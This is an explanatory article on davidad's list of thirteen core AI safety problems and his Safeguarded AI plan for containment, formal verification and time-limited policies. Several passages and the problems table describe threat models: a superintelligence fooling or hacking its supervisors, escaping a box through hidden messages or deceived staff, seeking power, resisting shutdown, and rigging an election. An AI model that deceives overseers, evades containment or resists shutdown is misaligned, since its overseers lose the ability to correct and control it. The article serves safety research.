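# davidad's list of core AI safety problems and his plan to solve them

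## The post, its thirteen problems and the plan behind it

The software engineer David Dalrymple, known as davidad, published *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* on 26 August 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers present and criticise ideas. AI safety here means the effort to keep highly capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. davidad lists thirteen obstacles to that effort and explains how his single plan would deal with each, "if it turns out to be feasible".

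The plan is older than the post. In December 2022 davidad wrote *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he called an early draft. In it he asked how to build an AI system that would help end the "acute risk period", when somebody could cause a catastrophe with AI, without adding worse dangers. The list began as a tweet that he kept referring back to and wanted to give a more permanent home. In August 2023 he expanded it with short accounts of how the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) would handle each problem.

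The plan has two names in the current text. davidad later edited the introduction to call it Safeguarded AI, "formerly known as" OAA, but the thirteen answers are still labelled "OAA Solution". In March 2024 he marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated and stopped using OAA as a proper noun. Strictly, OAA is the plan, and Safeguarded AI is the £59 million research programme that grew out of it at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

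Before joining ARIA, davidad co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked as a senior software engineer at Twitter, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. He led the programme for almost three years and then handed it to his colleague Nora Ammann, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes. He is now its technical adviser. The research organisation FAR.AI lists his publications on its page *David A. Dalrymple (davidad)*. They include *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper on the wider family of approaches to which OAA belongs.

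### The basic terms

OAA separates jobs that a single trained network often does together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. As a precedent, davidad cited MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that plans with a learned model. He guessed that it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so separating the jobs need not make a system weak. He also conceded that nobody trained MuZero's model to be understandable to people, as OAA would require.

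A *world model*, in OAA, is an explicit mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. A *specification* is a formal statement of what a plan must achieve and what it must not cause. A *policy* is a rule, here often a small neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. *Formal verification* means proving that a system has some property in every situation the model allows, whereas testing covers only the situations people try. The proof takes the form of a *proof certificate*, a mathematical object that a small trusted program can check. Like a sudoku solution, a certificate may be very hard to find but easy to check.

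*Knightian uncertainty* means that the probabilities themselves are not known exactly. Suppose engineers know only that a new kind of pump has a yearly chance of failure between 1% and 5%. Instead of settling on 3%, they keep the whole range and accept a plan only if it works for every value in it. davidad wants the entire world model built this way, as a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. He calls such a model "infra-Bayesian", after a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. A commenter who restated the plan under the 2022 post explained the hope behind it, which is that for any harmful policy, at least one model in the set should reveal the harm, so the policy would fail the check. But the set must not be too wide, because if it includes a world where every pump breaks on the same day, no plan for a water supply will pass.

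### From world model to shutdown

Supplying clean water is one of the few constructive tasks davidad names in the post, so it makes a good example. The steps below are his, but the details are invented. Suppose several towns in one river basin want an AI to design and run their water supply for five years.

Work begins on the world model. AI assistants of roughly human ability draft formal models of rainfall, river flow, treatment chemistry and the wear on pumps. They also draft the links between levels of description, so that a phrase like "safe to drink" can be translated into concentrations of particular substances. Scientists and engineers review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code, and a version-control system records who has approved which part and where the reviewers disagree. Some of the assistants generate courses of events that the current model allows but people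 would find very surprising, which should expose errors such as water flowing uphill.

The towns, and anyone else with a stake in the river, then negotiate a specification. Assistants help each party express its wishes in the model's formal language. Some assistants again look for bad cases, which are outcomes that satisfy everything written down so far but that people would hate. One example would be filling every tap by draining a wetland downstream, and the parties would add a clause against it. The specification must also exclude catastrophes in general. davidad expects that to take a great deal of effort, though less than writing down everything humans value.

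The plan first uses a very powerful AI at this stage. The AI runs inside a sealed computing environment and searches for a policy to operate the reservoirs, treatment works and pumps, and for a proof that the policy meets the specification. A verified simulator tests each candidate policy against ways it could go wrong. In the 2022 draft, this search produces policies that trade off the parties' wishes differently, and a bargaining procedure selects one.

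A separate checker, which people have verified, accepts or rejects the certificate, so the AI can use its intelligence to shorten the computation but not to get a wrong result accepted. If the checker rejects the certificate, the policy stays in the box. If it accepts, the stakeholders receive reports on what would happen with and without the policy, and they decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote.

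Only the policy leaves the box, and it is much smaller than the AI that found it. It makes high-level decisions and hands detailed work, such as running one treatment plant, to subordinate policies with very short time horizons. After five years the shutdown timer runs out and the policy stops. The towns can then commission another, based on a corrected model or different wishes.

The policy davidad had in mind for ending the acute risk period would build infrastructure on a planetary scale, with a time limit of decades. A regional water supply would not be enough to end that period, so each step would have to work at planetary scale.

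### What has to be true, and the 30% estimate

In 2022 davidad stated four hypotheses on which the plan depends:

- *Scientific sufficiency*: people can obtain a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that they understand as well as they understand existing science.
- *Deontic sufficiency*: there are features of the world's course, intelligible to people, such that keeping all of them near zero makes existential safety very likely, and a policy can feasibly do so.
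- *Model-checking feasibility*: with the help of AI, formal verification can establish strong enough bounds on a policy's behaviour, and can do so soon enough to matter.
- *Time-bounded optimisation*: developers can train a capable system under a time limit so that it avoids locking in the future beyond that limit. Of this one he was "pretty confident".

He argued that if any of the four failed, the failure would show before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for model-checking, because no system is deployed without a certificate. It is less convincing for the first two. If nobody has modelled how a new treatment chemical reacts with old lead pipes, the certificate can be valid and the water still poisonous. An omitted clause in the specification would do similar damage. Reviewers and AI assistants search for surprising cases to catch such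 gaps, but no proof guarantees that they will find them all.

davidad was frank about the odds. A commenter on the 2023 post worried that the plan relied on unfinished mathematics, which might not be ready in time or might never yield algorithms efficient enough for so ambitious a project. That was "basically correct", he replied. OAA was more like a research agenda, with a story about how one would put the results together, than a piece of engineering that humanity knew how to carry out. "Even I think it's only about 30% likely to work in time." He added that he would love humanity to have a more feasible plan, and that finding one was still an open problem.

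As a rough guide, if we assume that the time-bounded hypothesis is certain and the other three are independent, and ignore politics, an overall chance of 30% corresponds to about 67% for each of the three. That is fairly optimistic for three very hard research problems, even though 30% sounds modest.

He backed a plan with such odds because he thought time was short. When someone suggested in 2022 that people should look for ways to trust AI systems without vetting every change to their world models, he agreed and said he would prefer to trust them as something like virtuous moral agents. But he feared that this work would not succeed before somebody built artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. OAA was meant to give that work more time.

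### The thirteen problems

davidad did not claim to have discovered the problems. Under most of them he links to earlier work, in one case to an essay by Vernor Vinge from 1993. The table gives each problem with his answer. Its last column shows how many current research agendas Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists under that problem. Two terms recur: a *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human, and a *pivotal process* is a course of action that ends the acute risk period.

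| No. | Problem | davidad's answer | Agendas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human values are fragile and hard to specify | Specify only the absence of catastrophe and a few bounded tasks, in terms grounded in science | 24 |
| 2 | Corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction and shutdown, is "anti-natural" | Build in a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button | 6 |
| 3 | Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | Accept this, agree on the objectives internationally and control computing hardware | 1 |
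| 4 | Goals that looked right in training go wrong in new situations | Prove bounds that hold across the whole model, with certificates | 29 |
| 5 | Instrumental convergence: most goals give an AI reasons to seek power | Set a bounded task with a capped score, and penalise departures from the status quo | 8 |
| 6 | Pivotal processes probably need plans too complex for people to understand | Let people check the model's concepts and the specification, and let software check the plan | 0 |
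| 7 | A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | Have people audit formal specifications instead of judging how plans appear to turn out | 26 |
| 8 | A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | Formally verify the computing environment and the checker beforehand | 13 |
| 9 | Humans cannot be full parties to a "values handshake", a deal in which superintelligences merge their goals | Keep the AI in a box and extract only bounded plans that respect human boundaries | 3 |
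| 10 | Humanlike minds or goals are not necessarily safe (his example is Joseph Stalin) | Do not rely on humanlike minds for transformative tasks | 3 |
| 11 | Somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, perhaps a stolen one | Put effectively global limits on computing power, and monitor them | 3 |
| 12 | A boxed superintelligence gets out through hidden messages or by deceiving staff | Limit the complexity of plans, control physical access and erase the system if intruders break in | 8 |
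| 13 | Pivotal processes ought to be as close as possible to fair improvements for everybody | Accept models and specifications from all stakeholders and compute a fair bargain | 4 |

Many of the answers share the same parts of the plan. Those on misgeneralised goals, complex plans and hacked supervisors rely mainly on formal proof. The timer deals with shutdown and also removes much of the incentive to seek power, because any power gained would have to be useful before the deadline. Nearly all the technical answers depend on the world model, so one serious defect in it would undermine several of them at once. The answers on dangerous capabilities and rival developers depend instead on what governments agree to.

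### How other researchers have used the list

The counts in the table come from Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The reviewers sorted recent work into about 70 agendas and gave their "best guess" as to which of davidad's problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. The column adds up to 128 because many agendas are labelled with several problems. Misgeneralised goals, fooled supervisors and hard-to-specify values account for 79 of those labels. So the reviewers think that most technical research, if it works, will help with what AI systems aim at and with whether people can tell what those aims are.

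The counts measure neither effort nor progress. An agenda adds one to the count for each problem it is labelled with, whether it has an estimated three full-time researchers, like one on the learning theory of agents, or more than a hundred, like one on attacking current models to expose their faults. Every label also assumes that the agenda succeeds. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of the areas. Under the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), one researcher said that he would not have listed problem 9 for his own agenda, and that he did not intend the work to "solve" most of the problems anyway.

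Low numbers can mislead because Arb Research leaves out policy, strategy and most work on restraining AI capabilities, which is where one would look for answers to problems 3, 11 and 13. In 2024 the reviewers said this was why those three hardly appeared and problem 6 did not appear at all. The zero for problem 6 in 2025 therefore does not mean that nobody is working on it. The 2025 review has an entry for davidad's own approach, and having software check plans that people cannot follow is close to the centre of that approach.

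The reviewers call the thirteen problems "noncanonical" and attribute them to one view of the field, which they label "orthodox". Much of the industry does not work from that view. In the 2024 edition, the largest agenda by staff was routinely adjusting language models by training them on feedback about their outputs. The reviewers estimated that more than a thousand people worked on it. Instead of listing the problems it could help with, they wrote that "this agenda implicitly questions this framing".

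## Specifying a safe task: catastrophe, power-seeking, shutdown and human approval

Before anyone can prove that a plan is safe, they have to define "safe" in terms that a very capable optimiser cannot satisfy in a disastrous way. Four of davidad's thirteen problems arise at this step: the difficulty of specifying human values (problem 1), corrigibility (2), instrumental convergence (5) and a superintelligence's ability to fool its human supervisors (7).

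### Asking for less than human values

An optimiser has no reason to spare anything its goal leaves out, such as the wetland downstream of the towns, and nobody has managed to list everything people would mind losing. In the 2023 list, davidad therefore proposes to specify only the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps "a handful of bounded constructive tasks". He calls this "de-pessimizing". It would give people more time to work on the harder problem of giving AI systems human values in full, which he saw very differently by 2026.

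In 2022 he described the target more exactly, as a property that any AI meeting all the demands of an ideal ethics would have, and that would guarantee the AI does not kill everyone. Meeting all those demands is far harder than not killing everyone, so he found it plausible that some property in between would be simple enough to formalise. His favourite candidate was respect for boundaries. A person or a household has an inside and an outside, and influence passes between them only through an interface, which statisticians call a Markov blanket. A specification could forbid the AI to break through this interface. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, reports his view that such a rule could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary.

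They also relay his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing at a concert by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* also gives a theoretical argument for short specifications. If people and an AI must agree on too many tasks, the minimum information they must exchange to guarantee agreement becomes impractically large. Small sets of values avoid this problem, and almost everyone could accept some of these sets without first agreeing on ethics.

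The risk of such a minimal specification depends on how long it has to hold. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. But the top-level policy he described in 2022 might run for decades. Kolly and Segerie warn that a partial solution could be risky over such a period, since the policy would have great influence on the world. The warning seems right, because many dangers that nobody thought to list will arise while a policy rebuilds infrastructure across the planet for thirty years.

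Even "no catastrophe" is hard to specify, because people must connect human concepts such as "alive" or "poisoned" to the physical processes through which an AI can act. davidad bases the definitions on physics and chemistry, which should stay the same however much AI changes the world.

### Auditing the specification

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their outputs, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns high ratings. A system much cleverer than its raters could earn high ratings with plans whose consequences only look good. davidad addresses problem 7 by taking the ratings out of the objective, so a policy isn't rewarded for impressing people. People audit the formal specification, and a plan's score depends on whether it meets that specification in the world model. They still watch simulated outcomes, but only to notice safety requirements they forgot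 to write down.

A commenter on the 2022 draft doubted that people would do any better with formal statements, since they judge these badly even when they are only a few hundred lines long. The commenter asked why not refer directly to the informal ways people decide whether a plan is good. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, davidad replied that those informal processes are "buggy and inconsistent", both between people and within one person. He added that the law has done much to reduce what is definitely bad by drawing increasingly formal lines around it.

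People audit the specification before the powerful AI starts its search, with help from assistants no smarter than themselves, so no superintelligence is trying to mislead them. But if they overlook a gap, the search may well find it later, because a plan that uses the gap can score higher than one that doesn't.

### Scoring plans without rewarding power

Even a modest goal can give an AI reasons to seek power. An AI that must maximize the probability of supplying clean water can always raise it slightly by taking control of one more thing that might go wrong. To address this, davidad proposes a scoring rule for a task small enough that a search can find the best plan.

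He starts with the measure of success, which should either have a floor and a ceiling or record only whether a catastrophe occurred. If the towns scored plans by litres delivered, with no upper limit, a slim chance of delivering an enormous amount could outweigh everything else.

The measure should also apply to the whole trajectory, which is the full course of events, including the AI's own actions. If only the final state counted, a plan that involved evicting a town's residents in the second year could still get a perfect score for clean tap water in the fifth.

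A yes-or-no measure of success still gives an AI a reason to seek power, because more control can nearly always raise its chance of success from 98% to 99.9%. So davidad proposes giving no extra credit for a probability of success above a reasonable level, such as 98%.

But the easiest plan that reaches the cap may still involve seizing power. The rule therefore subtracts a penalty for diverging from the status quo, which davidad defines as what would happen if no powerful AI acted.

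He gives no formula, so this formula and its numbers are only an illustration. Let p be a plan's probability of success and d its divergence penalty, and let the score be min(p, 0.98) − d. Suppose a modest plan has p = 0.985 and d = 0.01, and a power-seeking plan has p = 0.999 and d = 0.30.

| Rule | Modest plan | Power-seeking plan | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 0.985 | 0.999 | Power-seeking |
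| Cap only | 0.980 | 0.980 | Tie |
| Penalty only | 0.975 | 0.699 | Modest |
| Cap and penalty | 0.970 | 0.680 | Modest |

In this example the penalty would be enough without the cap, but the cap matters when the penalty is badly measured. Suppose the formula for divergence misses most of what the power-seeking plan does and gives it a penalty of only 0.02. That plan would then score 0.979 against 0.975 without the cap and win, but with the cap it would lose, by 0.960 to 0.970. The cap stops its extra probability from counting, so even a small difference in the penalty determines which plan wins.

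The cap does this only if some modest plan can reach it. For a task as hard as ending the acute risk period, the best modest plan might succeed 60% of the time. A power-seeking plan could then score up to 0.38 higher before reaching the cap, and only a large and accurate penalty would stop the AI from choosing it.

The penalty also gives the AI an incentive to interfere with human decisions. Say the model gives the mayor of one town a 70% chance of re-election, and the score treats her victory as the status quo. There is a 30% chance that events diverge if the AI leaves the voters alone, and no chance if it rigs the election for her. davidad's last step is meant to remove this incentive. The world model should have a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions, so that it contains some versions in which the mayor would win and others in which she would lose. The AI has to keep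 the largest divergence across all versions small. Leaving the voters alone causes no divergence in any version, while rigging the election causes a large one in every version where she would have lost. This works if the scorer compares each version with its own status quo, which is a natural reading of davidad's list, though he does not say so explicitly.

### Manipulation and the meaning of divergence

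The computer engineer Wei Dai tested the plan with one of the hardest catastrophes to define: "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane." The phrase comes from his earlier list of unusual AI disasters, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes. Under davidad's post, he asked how anyone could check whether an AI's argument is leading people astray without first specifying human values, or at least settling what good philosophical reasoning is.

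davidad replied that the plan avoids the accidental version of this. The powerful AI may submit only one kind of argument, namely that a certain small policy, combined with the world model, meets the specification. Such an argument is purely descriptive. People settle questions of value earlier, while they draft the specification. He granted that someone could misuse the system by replacing the deliberately vague model of human behaviour with a detailed model of how nervous systems respond to language. The policy that came out might well then try to persuade people. He counted that under problem 11, on rival developers. Without such misuse, he said, the divergence penalty and the uncertainty about human behaviour would steer the search away from propaganda.

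The reply deals well with an AI that argues its way past the checker. But the released policy also acts on people for years, and during that time only the penalty protects them. Dai saw this and asked how davidad meant to define divergence. He pointed out that anything useful the AI does will have butterfly effects on the future, so the rule must permit those and still forbid propaganda. Uncertainty about human behaviour makes this harder. If people in the model might react to a new reservoir in almost any way, then in some version of the model the reservoir changes the course of local politics, and the worst-case penalty is high for building anything.

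davidad did not answer in that thread. Another commenter did, while admitting that it was not a direct answer. The plan already requires worldwide agreement to carry out what the AI proposes, he suggested, so the AI may have little need to persuade anybody.

In May 2024, davidad gave a partial answer under the announcement of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. He described an objective that compares two sets of outcomes. The first contains what happens if the AI intervenes. The second contains the futures allowed by the model in which the goal is met. The AI should make the first set as similar to the second as possible. In the water example, it would not be penalized for clean water, since every future in the second set has that. It would be penalized heavily if it also fixed the result of every local election, because those results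 vary widely in the second set.

This explains how an AI could pursue a goal without being penalized for achieving it. But it changes the baseline from a world without powerful AI, as in the 2023 list, to a world in which the goal has somehow come about. That could go wrong when the goal is very unlikely. If the goal is that nobody builds dangerous AI for thirty years, for example, many of the futures that meet it may be ones in which a war or a plague wrecked the industry first. The goal would have to exclude those explicitly.

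In the same discussion, the researcher Joe Collman worried that a rule against making extra facts more likely could work against what people want, because no specification captures everything they care about and they want many facts outside it to stay very likely. He had also asked what specification would let him radically change his ideas without letting an AI drive him insane. davidad proposed avoiding that question for now. He thought that until value alignment is fully solved, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed beforehand, so general-purpose chatbots at that level would have to wait. Collman replied that this still allowed a malicious superintelligence to manipulate people indirectly, which he didn't expect from something called "guaranteed safe".

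davidad also said in that exchange that the plan would most likely fail through paralysis, with the AI doing nothing. Some valuable tasks should escape this. His example was robots that install solar panels without harming animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that speak to people only from a tightly structured script. He conceded that such tasks may "fall short of ending the acute risk period". This is a serious concession, because ending that period is what the plan is for.

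### Two strawberries and a missing demonstration

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) restated the plan in a comment on the 2022 draft. He used a standard puzzle in the field, in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and do nothing else of note. Once people had a world model that runs from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, they would write a logical statement that, in every model in the set, a given policy has a fairly high probability of producing the strawberries with no other high-level effect. Proving that statement for a policy would solve the puzzle.

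The set must be wide enough to expose a hidden scheme but not so wide that every sensible policy fails. Soares argued that if this balance is possible, a much smaller example should exist, perhaps a toy problem in which the only policies that pass show some new and milder kind of optimisation. By Soares's account, davidad agreed and said such a demonstration was on his list. Soares also warned that finding the policy amounts to building and aligning a general AI, and that whatever searches for it will put pressure on any weakness in the statement. Kolly and Segerie quote him as being "skeptical that davidad's technical hopes will work out" overall, though he gave davidad credit for having technical hopes and a plan that might be feasible if they did.

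In 2023 Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and they suggested starting with a toy version of the video game Super Mario. They also reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the theory. The field was still tiny in 2025. Arb Research's survey listed about three researchers for the learning theory of agents, the agenda that includes infra-Bayesianism. Few agendas in that survey relate to instrumental convergence, and penalties for side effects are only one way to approach it.

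### A timer in place of a shutdown button

MIRI researchers spent years on the problem of an AI with a shutdown button. An AI that does better by staying on has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, but if its designers compensate by rewarding shutdown, it may have a reason to get the button pressed. The researchers reportedly gave up without finding a design that avoids both problems.

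davidad's answer to problem 2 removes the button. The list refers to his post *You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow* (December 2022), whose title plays on Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The AI's total reward there is a sum over a fixed number of time steps T, plus one final term:

U = R(0) + R(1) + … + R(T − 1) + F

Each R is the reward for the task at one step and lies between a minimum and a maximum. F is zero if the AI has shut down by the deadline. Otherwise it is −C × T × (maximum − minimum), where the designer chooses a C greater than 1. The sum does not include anything that happens after the deadline.

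Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and earns between 0 and 1 point a minute, and let C be 100. The whole job is worth at most 10 points, and the penalty for failing to shut down is 1,000 points. If the robot has more than a 1% chance of still running at the deadline, its expected penalty is more than 10 points, so it would do better to fold nothing and switch itself off. The best policy therefore shuts down with a probability of at least 99%, or 1 − 1/C in general. The proof assumes that some policy can shut down with certainty. One commenter objected that a real machine can never be sure it has shut down, or even what time it is, and so might keep some control over the world as a precaution. davidad thought this incentive would be too weak to matter as long as the designer did not demand more reliability than the hardware can provide.

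In a comment on the 2023 list, Tom David asked what would stop such a system from persuading people to ignore the timer. davidad replied that it would have no reason to, since nothing after the deadline adds to its reward. An AI that had learned a goal other than the one in the formula might have a reason, but formal verification is supposed to rule that out.

The timer weakens the incentive to seek power but doesn't remove it. If taking over the world needs at least a day, the laundry robot gains nothing by starting. But davidad calculated that if the robot could protect itself from interference in two minutes, doing so would be worth the time whenever it saw more than a 20% chance of an early shutdown. The researcher John Wentworth added that other agents may have longer horizons. One of them might help with the laundry now in return for something that serves its own plans later, and the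 timer doesn't prevent such a trade.

davidad's most important caveat concerns scale. Any set of abilities and any time limit sufficient for saving the world, he wrote, would also be sufficient for taking control of it. In one comment he gave the top-level policy a limit of days, with human operators deciding each time whether to redeploy it, and at that length the timer is a strong restraint. Over the decades that he mentions in the 2022 draft it restrains very little, and safety then depends on the scoring rule and the proof.

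The timer also doesn't make an AI accept correction, because until the deadline the system still has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. When a commenter pointed this out in 2022, davidad agreed that his construction was hardly corrigibility and fitted better under "bounded optimisation". He later came to oppose corrigibility as a goal. Others still work on systems that people can stop at any moment. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would care how well it spends ten minutes but would have no preference between running for ten minutes and running for an hour, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

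### Harm after the deadline

A reward that counts only what happens before the deadline doesn't penalize harm that comes later. Suppose the towns' five-year policy stores treatment waste in a pit that will leak into the groundwater in year seven. The leak would not lower the policy's reward. In the 2024 discussion, Collman asked davidad whether time limits "throw out any acceptability guarantee" for what happens afterwards, and the thread contains no reply.

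The scoring rule could partly fix this by penalizing divergence from the status quo over the whole trajectory, which could count the waste already in the ground in year five. The towns could also require the river basin to have full reservoirs and no unlined pits on the last day. Both remedies need two things that the timer doesn't provide: a world model that includes slow processes such as seepage, and people who know which of today's conditions will cause trouble later.

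Protection against other people's AI systems has an end date too. A commenter on the 2023 list asked whether the absence of catastrophe was supposed to last forever or only for, say, ten years. A permanent ban would require deciding now which strange futures count as catastrophes. Tiny robots taking the world apart and recording it for use in some vast computation might be a disaster or might be what people had chosen, depending on moral details nobody can yet specify. A temporary ban avoids that decision, but a hostile AI could wait for it to end. The commenter then suggested that the protective system block every powerful AI that human experts had not approved with a cryptographic key. davidad confirmed that he had the temporary version in mind. The experts would then have until the timer ran out to find an AI they could safely approve.

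## Proving a plan safe: world models, certificates and containment

Even with a good specification, the towns in the river basin need to know how a policy will behave in conditions that were absent from its training data. Suppose its developers train it on forty years of records in which a low reading on the downstream gauge always meant that people were short of water. The policy learns to release water whenever the reading is low. Then a flood tears the gauge off its post, the reading drops to zero, and the policy opens the gates. It had learned to keep the gauge reading up, which had the same effect as supplying the towns in every case anyone had examined. This is goal misgeneralisation, problem 4 on davidad's list.

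### What a proof covers

More tests would catch the fault only if somebody thought to test a broken gauge. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad says that only an argument about all states can rule out such failures, and that people can make such arguments. His example is VNN-COMP, a competition for software that proves properties of neural networks. A proof about the towns' policy would cover the broken gauge even if nobody had thought to test one, provided that gauges can break in the model.

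Nobody can prove that a catastrophe will never happen, because an unlucky coincidence could always cause one. davidad therefore asks for a *sound bound*, a number that the probability of catastrophe under the model cannot exceed, though the probability may be far lower.

Say the towns' five-year policy acts in 30 steps of two months each, and the specification allows at most a 2% chance of catastrophe over the whole period. The model has too many states to check one by one, so the verification software groups similar states into blocks. For each block it finds a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in the next step, which must hold for every state in the block. If the highest ceiling is 0.001, the policy has at least a 0.999 chance of getting through each step, whatever happened before. Over 30 steps the chance of catastrophe is then at most

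1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 2.96%

and the checker rejects the plan. But perhaps the software had put nearly empty and half-full reservoirs in the same block, so that the worst case of one counted against the other. The engineers split the blocks, and the highest ceiling falls to 0.0006. The bound becomes

1 − 0.9994³⁰ ≈ 1.78%

and the same plan passes. Its risk was the same all along, and may have been lower than either figure. A coarse model can make the towns throw away a good plan, but as long as the ceilings are sound, it can't make them accept one that breaks the limit in the model.

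Nobody had to understand the policy to do this, which is davidad's answer to problem 6, plans too complex for people to follow. People need to check only the model's concepts and the specification. He expects that to be manageable because scientific principles are much simpler than engineering blueprints. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he gave the example of a graphics chip, which has billions of components, but the physics behind it is simple. He said the proofs could also be incomprehensible, as long as they rest on assumptions that the scientific community can just about understand. Auditing those assumptions could still take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI assistance.

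He also explained that the world model has to support answers to questions such as whether one can prove that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. It doesn't have to predict the weather fifteen years ahead, which is a common misunderstanding. Neural networks may help with the reasoning if the proof also bounds their errors. For instance, the equations of fluid flow are very hard to solve, but once a network proposes a solution, a checker can measure how far the solution departs from the equations.

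### A certificate in its simplest form

Multiplying ceilings step by step gives a weaker bound the longer a policy runs. One kind of proof certificate, the *supermartingale*, avoids this. It gives every state a danger score V, which is never negative and meets three conditions:

- At the start, V is at most 1.
- In every catastrophic state, V is at least some number β.
- From any other state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than V is now.

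The chance of ever reaching a catastrophe is then at most 1/β, for the same reason that a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever holding £50. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at £50 and come out ahead on average, which such games don't allow.

Suppose a reservoir's level starts six units above empty. Each week it rises by one unit with probability 2/3 or falls by one with probability 1/3, and the reservoir is too large to overflow. At level k, let V = 2^(6 − k), so that V is 1 at the start and 64 when the reservoir is empty. Each week V halves with probability 2/3 and doubles with probability 1/3. Its average weekly multiplier is (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 2) = 1, so the third condition holds at every level. The chance of ever running dry is therefore at most 1/64, or about 1.6%. The formula for V takes some ingenuity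 to find but can be checked with one line of arithmetic.

A policy could meet these conditions by doing nothing useful. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced a stricter version that also requires the score to keep falling on average until the system reaches its goal. This is one kind of certificate that davidad says the plan could use. For systems that change continuously, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee that the chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state is at least 1 − 1/β, which is 98% when β = 50.

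For most machines, nobody can guess a formula for V, so researchers train a neural network to compute the score. In the procedure that *VeRecycle* (2025) calls the state of the art, software searches for states where the network breaks a condition and uses those states to improve the network. The verifier checks the conditions separately, so nobody has to trust the network. *Training with Hard Constraints* also trains the policy and the certificate together. If they are trained separately, developers may retrain a failed policy repeatedly with little indication of what to change.

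So far the systems are small. Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three control tasks, and *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) illustrates its method with an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller must keep balanced. davidad doesn't expect one kind of certificate to be enough for a planet-scale system. He wants a new proof language in which some steps are neural certificates, others split a problem into cases, and a small, fast program checks them all.

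### The objection that it cannot scale

A commenter on the 2023 post did not believe that this kind of checking was feasible "even in principle", because the model would have far too many states and actions. The software would either run out of time and money before checking every case, or group states coarsely and give an answer that depended on how good the grouping was.

davidad agreed that the grouping is essential, that AI would have to learn most of it, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he denied that coarse groups make the result unreliable. For each pair of blocks, the software can record the lowest and highest probability of moving from one to the other. A bound that allows for the whole range is sound even if the original model has infinitely many states. It may be too loose to justify using the policy, in which case the policy stays in the box and the failure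 is "a flop rather than a foom". (Foom is slang for a runaway growth in an AI's power.)

This answers the worry about safety but not the one about usefulness. A sound method is still useless if it rejects every plan for ending the acute risk period. davidad's view was close to the commenter's, since he did not expect existing methods to scale well. Powerful AI would have to search for the certificates, which would require world models built from parts that fit together. "And I do think that is the hard part, actually!" he wrote.

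The difficulty arises even in one river basin. Hydrologists describe the river with differential equations, engineers describe pumps with failure probabilities, and programmers describe the control software with discrete states. A proof about the treatment plant might assume that the inflow never exceeds a certain rate, and a separate proof about the dam would have to establish that it doesn't. "Inflow" must mean the same thing in both proofs, and the assumptions must not be circular.

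### Has the problem only moved into the model?

Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that a proof can only be about a simplified representation of the world. In his example, engineers had proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software would run as designed, but their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. He saw no prospect of proving that a DNA synthesis machine is safe or that a chatbot will never misinform.

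Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and he would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also argued that even an AI model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. That is an objection to proving things about a large AI, but davidad's plan verifies only the small policy.

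Nora Ammann, who had worked on the ARIA programme since before its launch and now directs it, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepted that the guarantees concern a model, but argued that the model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature. The method needs a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows everything the real system might do and perhaps much that it would never do. This also removes the need for complete data on the initial conditions.

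She applied this to DNA. Dickson had argued that judging a new virus would take a simulation of an entire human body. Ammann proposed instead checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any could help the virus get in. The check would wrongly block some useful gene therapies, which she accepted. It is a much smaller task than simulating a body, but it would miss substances that cause harm without any virus entering a cell.

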